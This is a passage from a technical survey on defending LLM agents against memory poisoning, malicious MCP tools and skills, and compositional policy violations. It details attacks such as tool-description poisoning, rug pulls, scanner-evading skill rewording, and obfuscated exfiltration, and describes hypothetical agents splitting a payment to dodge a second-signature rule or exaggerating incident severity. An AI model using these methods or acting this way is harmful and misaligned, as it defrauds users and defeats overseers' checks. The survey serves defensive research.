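A better summariser would not solve this. Newer models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they left most account numbers unflagged when the attacker wrote them as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains the difference. Let *p*_L be the probability that a policy allows a payment to an account from a genuine record, and *p*_A the probability that it allows one to an account from a forged record. For any system that has only the text to go on,

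*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

Here *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. An attacker who imitates real notices perfectly reduces the distance to 0, and the system then accepts forged accounts exactly as often as genuine ones. A new supplier's first invoice poses this problem, which the system cannot solve by reading the invoice more skillfully.

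Fei and colleagues therefore let the agent read the summary but have a model write the policy only from the user's own messages. When a message arrives, the harness attaches an authentication code, a short tag that nobody can compute without a secret key. At compaction, it copies the tagged messages unchanged and adds another code covering the ordered list. Before a model writes the next policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the agent gets a policy that permits no calls. Checking the number protects prohibitions, because otherwise an attacker could make the harness omit a later message in which the user cancelled a payment.

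In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs in which the agent read the summary, seven attacks succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it. When the summary was supplied as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the users' tasks with the gate and 18 without it. It completed 27 in runs without compaction, so the loss came from compaction. The gate cannot help when the user lets a document determine the payee, for example by asking the agent to pay an attached invoice.

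### Content, derivation and origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) compares ways of deciding what a note in memory may do. A defence can judge the note's content, track the texts it was derived from, or bind its authority to the channel through which the information first arrived.

Judging content usually means asking a language model whether a note looks malicious. This catches blatant instructions and needs no records, but a false account number looks like a true one. When Louck set such a judge to let all legitimate actions through, 25.9% of disguised attacks succeeded. At a stricter setting, only 3.7% succeeded, but the judge blocked two thirds of legitimate actions.

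Tracking derivation means keeping links from each note to its sources and refusing to act on a note with an untrusted source. This works while the links survive. If the system cannot trace a note to its sources, it must either allow the note, which helps the attacker, or refuse it, which blocks legitimate work.

Louck calls the removal of an untrusted origin laundering, and describes three channels for it:

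- The agent's own summary: the agent rewrites the email in its own words, and the link to the email disappears.
- A trusted tool's echo: the agent passes the attacker's account number to a trusted tool, for instance to check its format, and the tool returns the number in its answer.
- Manufactured corroboration: the attacker plants the same number in several emails or pages, so that they seem to confirm each other.

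The table gives success rates over eight models. The laundered rate is an average over the three channels.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking derivation | 0% | 47% |
| Binding authority to origin | 0% | 0% |

Louck built the stand-ins for the rival defences, so these figures compare types of rule, not finished products. A stricter version of derivation tracking refused every note of uncertain origin. This stopped laundering through summaries but still let through 74% of the tool-echo attacks, because their link to the trusted tool was genuine.

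Origin binding works in four steps:

1. When an item enters memory, the monitor labels it by the channel it arrived on: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an outside source. The wording of the item has no effect on the label.
2. Anything made from an outside item keeps the outside label. This includes the agent's summaries and the output of any tool that received the item.
3. When the agent proposes a payment or another consequential action, the monitor checks whether the important value, such as the payee, came from an outside item.
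4. If it did, the monitor allows the action only if two independent trusted sources give the same value or the user approves this exact action. An approval works once, for one tool, payee and amount.

The payment agent's note about a known supplier would keep the email's label as outside content, so the agent could not use it to pay anyone. The company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank could together provide the authority the note lacks. A first invoice may have neither, in which case the user has to approve the payment. The harness could then save the payee as approved by the user, without letting the model write the entry, so that later runs could treat the supplier as known.

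Louck described this design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program called TLC to check every state that a small version can reach. With three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources, there are 3,270 states. No outside item causes a consequential action in any of them without corroboration or approval. For rules based on content or derivation links, TLC found a sequence that breaks the guarantee, in which an outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it. TLC also verified that no single step can break an invariant that includes the guarantee. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of slots and sessions.

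The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that the trusted sources are independent and that the attacker cannot approve actions in the user's name. When Louck let an attacker take over two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The monitor must also know which item supplied the payee. Louck concedes that this is hard in an agent whose inner workings the monitor cannot see, and that one of the supporting studies relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade. The rule about tools also seems to leave a gap, because it checks the inputs of only one call at a time. If the agent enters a false number in an accounting program and looks it up a week later, the lookup has no untrusted input.

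In practice, it is hard to tell what a summary was made from. The safe assumption is that it was made from everything in the context, but then a single email can remove the authority of every note from that run. Zhan and colleagues tried a similar rule, giving each note the lowest authority of any source in the conversation. Forbidden and permitted actions both fell to 5.1%. Louck's agent carried out all the legitimate actions in the main test, but trusted sources could corroborate those actions, so the result does not show how often a real user would have to step in. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, which would keep the low-authority label from spreading so far.

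### Detection from behaviour

A monitor could instead look for the pattern that a poisoned note leaves in the trace. An agent that sends data to an address stored in memory has to retrieve the address first. Leong examined 289 successful attacks in which the agent could get the address only through a logged memory call, and in every one the retrieval came before the send. A classifier built on such features reached an AUC of 0.990. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell to 0.907 when Leong kept related cases out of the test data.

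Both figures measure how well the classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones, all in runs with poisoned memory. Harmless runs can contain the same pattern, because an agent that pays a regular supplier also retrieves the account number and then pays. Across 13 models, the pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of all runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be genuine. Checking the recipient did not solve the problem, because that check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

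The pattern also disappears if the harness loads memory without a tool call. In the rebuilt MINJA attack, it appeared in all 80 successes where the agent searched the memory itself, and in none of the 141 where the harness supplied the records. Logging the harness's retrievals would make it visible again.

Detection can also prevent a theft only if the harness holds the payment until the detector finishes, and even then the detector may misclassify the run. A rule based on the payee's origin doesn't depend on identifying an attack, because it holds honest and fraudulent payments alike until somebody confirms the account. A detector is more useful afterwards, when it can help an investigator find the runs that used a poisoned note.

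### Signs that a memory defence is failing

A log of prompts and tool calls does not record what happened to a note between runs. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever text or state passes between the outside world, the context, the conversation history and memory. They count eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, memory writes and delegation to another agent. Each record identifies what went in and what came out, with labels for source and trust. In 240 runs with deliberate faults, these records revealed violations that tool logs missed, though the researchers chose the faults themselves.

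The clearest sign of failure in such records is a label that gains authority during a rewrite, as when text from an email becomes a note with the user's authority. Another is a prohibition that was in the context before compaction but not after. Simple code can check whether account numbers have survived, but finding a paraphrased prohibition takes a model, which can make mistakes. An auditor can also pick a completed payment and trace the payee's number back to its source. If the number can be traced only to one of the agent's own notes, the defence has failed to preserve its origin.

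A system can also get good results despite a failure. Zhan and colleagues found no false gain in authority in only one configuration, and it had saved none of the 350 claims that the user had not made. When they added a general warning that memory might be unreliable, forbidden actions fell to 26.2%, but permitted actions also fell, to 26.1%. The models had become more reluctant to act without getting any better at telling the cases apart. A test should therefore use pairs of cases that differ only in the source of the claim.

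Louck recommends watching for a channel that suddenly produces an unusual number of trusted labels, and for refusals that cluster on one source. Either may mean that an attacker has taken over a channel or that somebody has misconfigured it. A growing number of approval requests is also a bad sign, because a user who sees too many will stop reading them. If a false account number comes back after an operator has deleted the note that introduced it, the number has spread to other entries. The operator then has to search the whole store and the list of accounts the agent has already paid.

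## Checking tools whose descriptions and code can change

The payee check works only if `get_transactions` returns the bank's real records and `send_money` pays the account it is given. A third party may supply both tools through an MCP server, and can change them after the user has approved them. An attacker who controls a tool may not need to deceive the model.

### What an agent reads about a tool

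Before the model chooses a tool, it receives the name, description and input schema (the list of parameters) of every available tool, so a sentence in a tool's description can affect the model even if it never calls that tool. According to the Model Context Protocol's tools page, a definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations.

An attacker can use a tool's parameters to collect information. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a national park lookup tool with a parameter for the language model's name. The lookup doesn't need the name, but the model tends to fill in whatever parameters it finds, which sends the name to the server. The model may also call an attacker's tool by mistake if it has the name of a trusted tool plus a suffix such as "_v1". After a call, the tool's results and error messages enter the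 context, where a false error message can direct the agent to use another tool to recover.

Annotations describe how a tool behaves, for instance whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses in a blog post that every annotation is only a hint. If a harness skips user confirmation for tools marked as read-only, an attacker can avoid that check by marking a harmful tool as read-only.

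### Poisoned descriptions, replaced definitions and hostile code

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which an attacker runs a server and writes instructions into a tool's description. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. In the payment example, a currency converter's description could include an instruction to put a certain account number into every transfer. The payee check would refuse those transfers, because no lookup returned the number. But it would not stop the same description from making the agent email the user's transaction history to a stranger.

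A tool's description may also be harmless when the user approves it and change later, which security researchers call a rug pull. Bühler and colleagues tested a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to include instructions to read a configuration file and collect the keys in it. Lotfi and Karim note that many clients never recheck a definition after the first approval.

An attacker who controls a tool's code can leave its description unchanged. postmark-mcp was a package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Lotfi and Karim report that it behaved correctly for fifteen releases. Then somebody added one line of code that copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and the package reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. The model received no hostile text. The trace would have shown an ordinary email to the intended recipient, because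 the tool made the copy itself.

Reading the source code may not reveal such a change. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a function, taken from a fake Google Maps server, that builds the attacker's address from numeric character codes, so a reviewer who searches the file for unfamiliar addresses won't find it.

A similar line in `send_money` would defeat the payee check. The model proposes the supplier's account, the monitor finds it in an earlier lookup and allows the call, and the tool then pays somebody else. If the same server provides `get_transactions`, it can also falsely report that the supplier received the money. The user would discover the theft only from a bank statement that didn't come through that server. It is safest for the bank to run the server itself, since the policy already trusts the bank's records.

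### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and the instructions, and the folder may also contain scripts. The agent normally sees only the name and description until it decides the skill is relevant. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that malicious content can be in any of these parts. Because skills exist to tell the agent what to do, a hostile instruction is less conspicuous in a skill than in an email. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) compares skills to browser extensions, because users install both from strangers and an update can silently change them.

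In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether changing only the text of a skill's main file could get the skill noticed, get it chosen and get it past its registry's checks. They used 100 skills from ClawHub, the skill registry of the agent OpenClaw.

To get a skill noticed, an attacker can append tokens that bring its file closer to a search term such as "travel". In a vector search, a skill altered with up to 20 such tokens ranked in the top ten in 80% of cases against the 20 leading skills in its category. Under a ranking that also counts downloads, as ClawHub's does, an altered skill with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases.

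The researchers then gave an agent two skills that differed only in one sentence of their descriptions, such as an exaggerated claim about what the skill could do. Four models chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials on average, whereas a model that ignored the sentence would have chosen it about half the time.

To test the registry's checks, the researchers built a local copy of ClawHub's scanning process and added malicious instructions to 47 clean skills, making two versions of each. The scanners flagged every version when the instruction was blunt, but they rated about 32% only as suspicious, and ClawHub's policy leaves suspicious skills available with a warning. When the researchers reworded the instructions to sound like routine automation, 73.9% escaped a blocking verdict. All of them escaped when the instruction came after the first 10,000 characters of a long file, because the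 language model that reviews skills never read that far. A registry can fix the length problem by reviewing the whole file, but the rewording exploits the reviewer's judgement and has no such simple fix.

Published figures on how many skills are dangerous differ widely. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. Saha and colleagues cite one audit that found critical issues in 13.4% of skills and another that found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. These figures are compatible because many vulnerabilities are unintentional. The low share of malicious skills is less reassuring if the publishers of those skills can push them up the search results.

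### Measured attacks on tools

Microsoft's June 2026 taxonomy of agent failures, as cited by Lotfi and Karim, counts 99 MCP-related CVEs reported in 2025. A CVE can record a flaw that nobody has exploited, so the count reflects security bugs in MCP software, not how often attackers publish hostile tools. Many developers are exposed to these bugs. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, although automated systems probably account for many of them.

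Zhang and colleagues measured how models respond to hostile tools. They took 304 working tools from a public platform, modified them to make 405 attack tools, and ran 2,000 attacks on ten models. The tools actually ran, and the researchers then inspected the agent's workspace to see whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
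|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the description | 20.21% | 48.85% |
| Parameter the task does not need | 76.50% | 98.75% |
| Result that imitates the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| False error message | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| Similar name, followed by a false error | 14.62% | 0.00% |

GPT-5 almost always ignored instructions in tool results but followed nearly half of those in tool descriptions, so a model's resistance in one part of the interface is poor evidence of its resistance in others. The high figures for unneeded parameters may not hold for sensitive data, because the parameter in the published example is only for the model's name, and a model might be more careful with a password.

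The average success rate across all twelve attacks was 40.35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because the attacker also needs the model to use tools well. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern well, since it completed 84.33% of the users' tasks under attack, the second-highest share, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may differ.

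A classifier trained to recognise risky tool use reduced the average attack success rate to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. Part of this loss is hard to avoid with simple blocking, because a call fails if the defence removes a parameter that the task doesn't need but the tool requires. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 types of attack on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor and also found some that succeeded on every attack surface it examined.

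### What MCP requires and what it recommends

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but the server itself may be hostile.

A server may change its list of tools over time. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new rule that the list must not vary from one connection to another. The tools page adds that it must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection, which appears to rule out a weather tool that changes after its third call. A hostile operator can ignore the rule, or change the tool on a certain date instead. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials, so a security team that inspects a server from its own account may not see the same tools as the server's users.

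When the tool list changes, a server that supports notifications SHOULD send one to subscribed clients, but an attacker can withhold it. None of the mandatory rules on the tools page requires a client to compare the new definition with the old one, verify a signature or ask the user for approval again.

Most of the protection for users is in the recommendations. Clients should show which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and display a call's inputs before sending them. A user who reads those inputs could notice an unneeded parameter. Clients should also pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct mistakes such as a mistyped date, but this also allows false error messages to reach the model.

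### Steps for checking a tool

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agent security and concludes that safe tool use depends less on the model's reading of natural language than on interfaces that state explicitly what a tool may do and how far to trust it. An organisation can implement much of this in the harness without waiting for the protocol to change.

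Checking tools starts with an inventory of every server, tool and skill that the agent may load, with its publisher and version. The harness refuses to load anything else, which blocks unapproved tools and lookalikes from other servers. The inventory cannot identify a server by the name it gives itself, because such names may not be unique, according to the specification. It could use the server's network address and cryptographic key instead. Neither an inventory nor a listing in a public registry shows whether a tool is safe.

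The harness then computes a hash of each whole definition. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the input changes. Let *D*₀ be the approved definition, *D* the one the server returns now, and *H* the hash function. The harness admits the tool only if

*H*(*D*) = *H*(*D*₀)

A program that compares the hash of a tool's current definition with that of the approved one must first write both definitions in the same format, because a different order of fields would also change the hash. The comparison must cover the schemas and annotations as well as the description, and must happen before any of the text enters the context. This detects every replaced definition, but it misses descriptions that were already poisoned at approval and changes in the tool's code.

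If the server runs on the user's machine, the harness can hash the code too and keep using the approved version. A user who had stayed on the fifteenth release of postmark-mcp would have avoided the attack. But staying on an old version also means missing security fixes, which can be harmful, judging by the number of MCP-related CVEs. With a remote server, the user cannot normally see which code is running.

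A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain private key approved a file. It stops an outsider from altering a package in the registry or on its way to the user, but not a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen the key. If the publisher of postmark-mcp added the hostile line, the release would have carried a valid signature.

Any change to a tool's hash should disable the tool until somebody approves the new version. The approver needs to see exactly what changed, since a new sentence is easy to miss in a long description. Requiring a new approval closes the gap that the NSA found in many MCP implementations, but its effectiveness depends on how well the approver reviews the change. Recording each approved hash in a tamper-evident log helps an investigator establish which definition a run used.

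The organisation also needs to limit what the code can do. Many MCP servers run on the user's machine with all of the agent's privileges. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, similar to the permissions of an Android app, that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. A sandbox enforces the manifest without changes to the server. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests from the source code of popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers. Those who replied said that 80.9% were correct as they stood. The sandbox added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

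AgentBound could stop the fake Google Maps server from contacting the attacker's address. But a manifest generated from malicious code may permit the malicious behavior, so someone has to review it. The sandbox also cannot detect misuse of a permission that the tool needs. For example, postmark-mcp had to contact the mail service, so a blind copy sent through that service would look like permitted traffic. Similarly, a malicious `send_money` tool could use its permitted connection to the bank to pay the wrong account, within the limits of its access token. A sandbox on the user's machine also cannot control code running on a remote server.

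Finally, the harness should label tool results as untrusted, so that instructions in them have no authority. It can also check a result against the tool's output schema, which catches unexpected fields but not false values in the right format. The payment agent needs one exception, because its policy lets the result of `get_transactions` justify a payment. The policy should limit that exception to one specific server and one approved tool definition. If the policy identifies the tool only by name, an attacker can offer another tool called `get_transactions` that returns a false account number.

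### Verifying an action before committing it

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, published a defence in January 2026 that checks what the agent proposes to do with its tools. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes constraints from the user's request alone. For the payment agent, these might allow one transfer, to the supplier on the invoice.
2. A sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, leaving out commands and false urgency.
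3. The agent drafts several possible sequences of actions without executing them.
4. A verifier checks whether each draft respects the constraints, and then whether the user's request requires it.
5. The agent executes a draft that passes. If a draft fails, the agent goes back and tries another.

The researchers tested VIGIL in an environment with 496 tools, using 959 attacks delivered through tool descriptions, results and error messages. A task under attack counted as completed only if the agent also resisted the attack.

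| Measure | Qwen3-max, no defence | Qwen3-max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 73.83% | 8.13% | 58.92% | 11.99% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 15.95% | 27.53% | 12.93% | 18.46% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 79.59% | 74.49% | 65.31% | 40.82% |

Much of VIGIL's protection comes from its verifier. Without the verifier, 45.05% of attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded. VIGIL's effect on harmless tasks depends heavily on the model, and Gemini completed over a third fewer of them with VIGIL than without it.

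The verifier is a language model, so VIGIL makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee that they fail in every run. Its worst result was on Gemini, where 37.99% of attacks using tools described as improved versions of other tools succeeded. Such a description contains no command for the sanitiser to remove, and using a better tool seems consistent with the user's request.

VIGIL also checks only the call the agent proposes, not the code that runs it. It would have approved an email through postmark-mcp, because the call named only the intended recipient.

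## Why permitted actions can add up to a forbidden run

An agent can break a rule even when every tool works as described and nobody is attacking it. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues give two examples, neither a reported incident. In the first, a scheduling agent works on a 5G mobile network, which operators divide into slices, each with its own share of the capacity. The agent repeatedly takes a little capacity from the public-safety slice. Each reallocation passes its local check, but the slice eventually misses its recovery deadline. In the second, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each one is justified, but together they violate a rule about the total observation time in a care pathway.

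The payment agent can do something similar. Suppose the company requires a second signature on any payment above €5,000, and a known supplier sends an invoice for €12,000. The bank rejects the transfer because the second signature is missing, so the agent pays the invoice in three instalments of €4,000 instead. Each payment goes to the correct payee and is below the limit, but nobody has given the second signature.

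Attackers can build such sequences deliberately, and *STAC* (2025) reports an average success rate above 90% for chains of harmless-looking tool calls. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends web requests can post an internal document to an outside server. They cite a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

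Checking every pair of tools would not be enough either. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone is open to all three.

### What a monitor can enforce in a single run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules an execution monitor can enforce. An execution monitor checks the steps of a running system and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Its decision can depend on everything that has happened in the run so far, but not on what will happen later or what the system would have done in a different run.

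Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation can be detected at some definite point in a single run. Whether a run violates the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor has no access to others. The violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run may repair it, because the monitor has to act before any repair could happen.

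Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that means "no file read" and moves to a second state at the first read, after which it blocks every attempt to send. Reading and sending are each allowed, but sending after reading is not. A per-action check keeps no record of earlier reads, so it would have to forbid reading or sending altogether, or miss the violation.

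The rule about second signatures is also a safety property if it covers the total paid on each invoice. A monitor that adds up the instalments would refuse the second one, which would bring the total to €8,000. A hospital could handle discharges in the same way if it wrote its rule as a running total. Several monitors working together enforce all of their safety rules, so an organisation can add a rule without rewriting the others, although each new rule may block more legitimate work.

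"The agent pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because the agent might still pay no matter how long it has waited. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the agent, because the deadline would then pass with the invoice unpaid. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to distinguish actions that a monitor can block from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

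The 5G case has the same difficulty. A monitor can stop the agent, but that does not restore the public-safety slice in time. The monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, refusing any reallocation that would leave the slice too little capacity to recover. Somebody would first have to work out how much capacity the slice needs to recover.

A monitor also needs the facts its rule refers to. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, simulated two agents that each had to resolve one security incident before a deadline. They competed for a shared slot, which went to the more severe incident. An agent could delay the other by interfering with the other's incident or by exaggerating the severity of its own. Both agents could have met their deadlines without doing either.

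Without a defence, the second agent missed its deadline in 15 of 40 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 40 with DeepSeek V3.2. A monitor that refused any action on the other agent's incident reduced both figures to zero. When a language model did the same job, the second agent missed one deadline, because of an exaggerated severity. Neither defence could detect the exaggeration, because an agent is allowed to change the severity of its own incident. A single-run monitor could catch it if it received the correct severity from a source other than the agent, but Kanchi leaves open where that would come from.

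### Rules that compare runs

Even a monitor with a perfect memory and all the relevant facts cannot enforce some rules. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all runs it can have. A hyperproperty allows or forbids whole systems rather than single runs, so it can depend on how a system's runs relate to each other. A relational property is a hyperproperty that does not reduce to a rule about single runs.

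For example, an operator may promise that the average response time over all runs will be below one second. A run with a three-second response does not break the promise if most others are fast, so one run is not enough to tell whether the promise was kept. Similarly, a system may have split a secret into three shares, so that anyone with all three can reconstruct it. The system may output one share in a run but must not output all three across its runs, so three runs that each look harmless can together break the rule.

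The classic relational property is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with secret clearance have no effect on what users without clearance can see. The test compares one run with a second run that leaves out the secret commands. If an uncleared user sees a difference, information has leaked. A single run cannot show whether information leaked, because the user might have seen the same thing without the secret commands.

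A monitor can even create a leak of this sort by refusing actions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the runs that output a fixed 0 or 1 leaves only runs that output the secret, so the system now reveals the bit even though every remaining run was allowed before. Engineers used to safety properties may not expect this, because removing runs can never break a safety property.

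### The purpose rule

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this theory to agents. They study runs in which every action passes its own check although the runs break the policy as a whole, and call these compositional authorization failures. Their policy has five parts:

- Intent: the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- Purpose: what the agent discloses depends only on information that the purpose authorises it to use.
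- Provenance: the agent's output does not derive from untrusted sources, or from other domains, in ways the policy forbids.
- Consent: each disclosure stays within what the user agreed to, and so does the total.
- Delegation: the agent uses authority it received from somebody else only after checking that it is still valid.

Every rule except the purpose rule mainly concerns single runs. Pandey and colleagues explain the purpose rule with an assistant scheduling a team meeting. The user lets it share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each message is acceptable. But if the interview caused the change, a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could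 learn something from the offer.

The formal rule covers every pair of runs *t* and *t*′ that the agent can have:

low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)) ⇒ α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′))

Here low(*t*) is the declared purpose and other inputs that need no protection, and hi(*t*) is the sensitive context the agent may read. The function *D* extracts the part of that context the purpose authorises, which in the example is the free/busy status of each slot. The agent's disclosures are obs(*t*), and α keeps the details that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and the recipient. If two runs have the same unprotected inputs and the same authorised context, the details α keeps must also be the same.

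The payment agent could break this rule even if every payment is correct and on time. Suppose it may pay an approved invoice on any day up to the due date. It may consider whether the balance covers the invoice, but not how large the balance is. If it pays at once when the account has plenty of money and waits until the due date when there is barely enough, a supplier who notices the pattern can tell when the company is short of cash.

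Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the purpose rule. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine an agent that can have only this run.
2. The rule then compares *t* only with itself. Its disclosure equals itself, so this agent complies.
3. An alarm on *t* would therefore be false, and the monitor has to accept *t*.
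4. Since *t* could be any run, the monitor accepts every run and detects nothing.

In the calendar example, a monitor that flags slot 11 would also flag an assistant that always offers slot 11 because its user likes late meetings. Reading the message more carefully does not help, because both assistants send the same message.

The result holds for any model driving the agent, any method the monitor uses to reach its decisions, and any choice of *D* and α. *D* and α still have to be chosen well, because they determine which disclosures count as violations. The result also depends on the strict condition about false alarms. Without it, a monitor could stop all leaks from the calendar by blocking every message after the assistant had read it, but that would also block every honest proposal.

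The purpose rule requires comparing runs only where the agent has some freedom to choose what it discloses. If the other rules already fix what it discloses, unauthorised information cannot influence the disclosure, and a single-run monitor can enforce the whole policy.

A language model can offer different slots in two identical situations, so a difference between two runs does not prove a leak. There is a leak only if the unauthorised information changes the probabilities of the agent's outputs. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence at the tool boundary, states a requirement of this kind. If two situations differ only in a secret, an observer should be able to tell the agent's outputs apart by no more than a small margin δ. The paper uses this as a standard and does not claim to meet it. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can show with certainty, for every possible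 agent, whether the outputs depend on the secret, because a very small dependence looks the same as none.

### How far existing defences reach

Pandey and colleagues divided violations of the five-part policy into eight classes. One is acting outside the user's task, and another is misusing delegated authority. In the two that concern provenance, information takes a forbidden path from an untrusted source, or a labelled value reaches an output where it does not belong. Two concern consent, which the agent can exceed in one disclosure or through several combined. The last two concern purpose, and they are using data labelled for a different purpose and the relational violation in the calendar example.

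They then asked which classes six published defences could detect.

| Defence | What it observes | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Per-tool approval | The current action, which a person approves | 0 of 8 |
| Task Shield | Each action and the user's goal | 1 of 8 |
| RTBAS | Labels on data and the dependencies between values | 3 of 8 |
| CaMeL | Control flow, data flow and permissions attached to values | 5 of 8 |
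| FIDES | Confidentiality and integrity labels | 7 of 8 |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and provenance | 7 of 8 |

None of the systems covers the relational purpose class. FIDES and SAFEFLOW cover six classes exactly. They also cover the flow of labelled values, but with some false alarms.

Labels miss the relational case because no secret value moves. The assistant never copies the word "interview" into its message, and slot 11 comes from the list of free slots that it may share. The secret affects only which slot the assistant picks. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Pandey and colleagues note that the designers of FIDES acknowledge that their system does not prevent it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in an extension of CaMeL to several agents, where untrusted data can influence which branch the plan takes and so change what an outsider sees.

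The zero for per-tool approval assumes that the person sees only the current action. A user who remembers the earlier approvals might well notice a third instalment. The other figures are upper limits, because Pandey and colleagues judged each defence by its published design and credited it with the most that the design could plausibly observe. They did not run the code, and a bug could make it perform worse. Running it would make little difference for the relational class, because the proof shows that a defence can catch such violations only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

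AL-SYNTH finds violations automatically by searching a small model of an agent with a logic solver, without using a language model. For the purpose rule, it runs two copies of the agent side by side and looks for a pair of runs with the same authorised information but different disclosures. The solver's results matched a complete enumeration of the possible runs in all 72 combinations of eight classes and nine levels of monitoring. This agreement shows that the solver works on these models, but not that the models describe a real deployment. The models had to be small because the number of possible runs grows quickly. One model had 29,337 violating runs at a length of seven steps.

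### Judges and live agents

Pandey and colleagues next gave the calendar violation to nine language models acting as judges. In ten scenarios with three repetitions each, every judge saw the agent's steps one at a time and decided whether to block each one. The table counts the repetitions in which the judge blocked at least one step or, in the last row, flagged the pair of runs.

| What the judge saw | Result, out of 30 |
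|---|---|
| The violation, one step at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi K2.6 |
| A harmless control, one step at a time | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the calendar violation together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama 4 Maverick |

Kimi blocked the violation about as rarely as it blocked the harmless control, so its three blocks look like general caution. The judges' results on the obvious violation show that they were not simply lenient. They could be expected to fail on single steps, since nothing they were shown could reveal the violation. The last row shows that most current models recognise the problem when they can compare the runs, but access to both runs does not guarantee a correct verdict.

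A program built on LangGraph, a common framework for agents, produced the same result. Its guard checked permissions, purpose labels, provenance and consent at each step and allowed all three steps in both runs, even though the assistant offered different slots in each. An auditor that compared the two runs flagged them.

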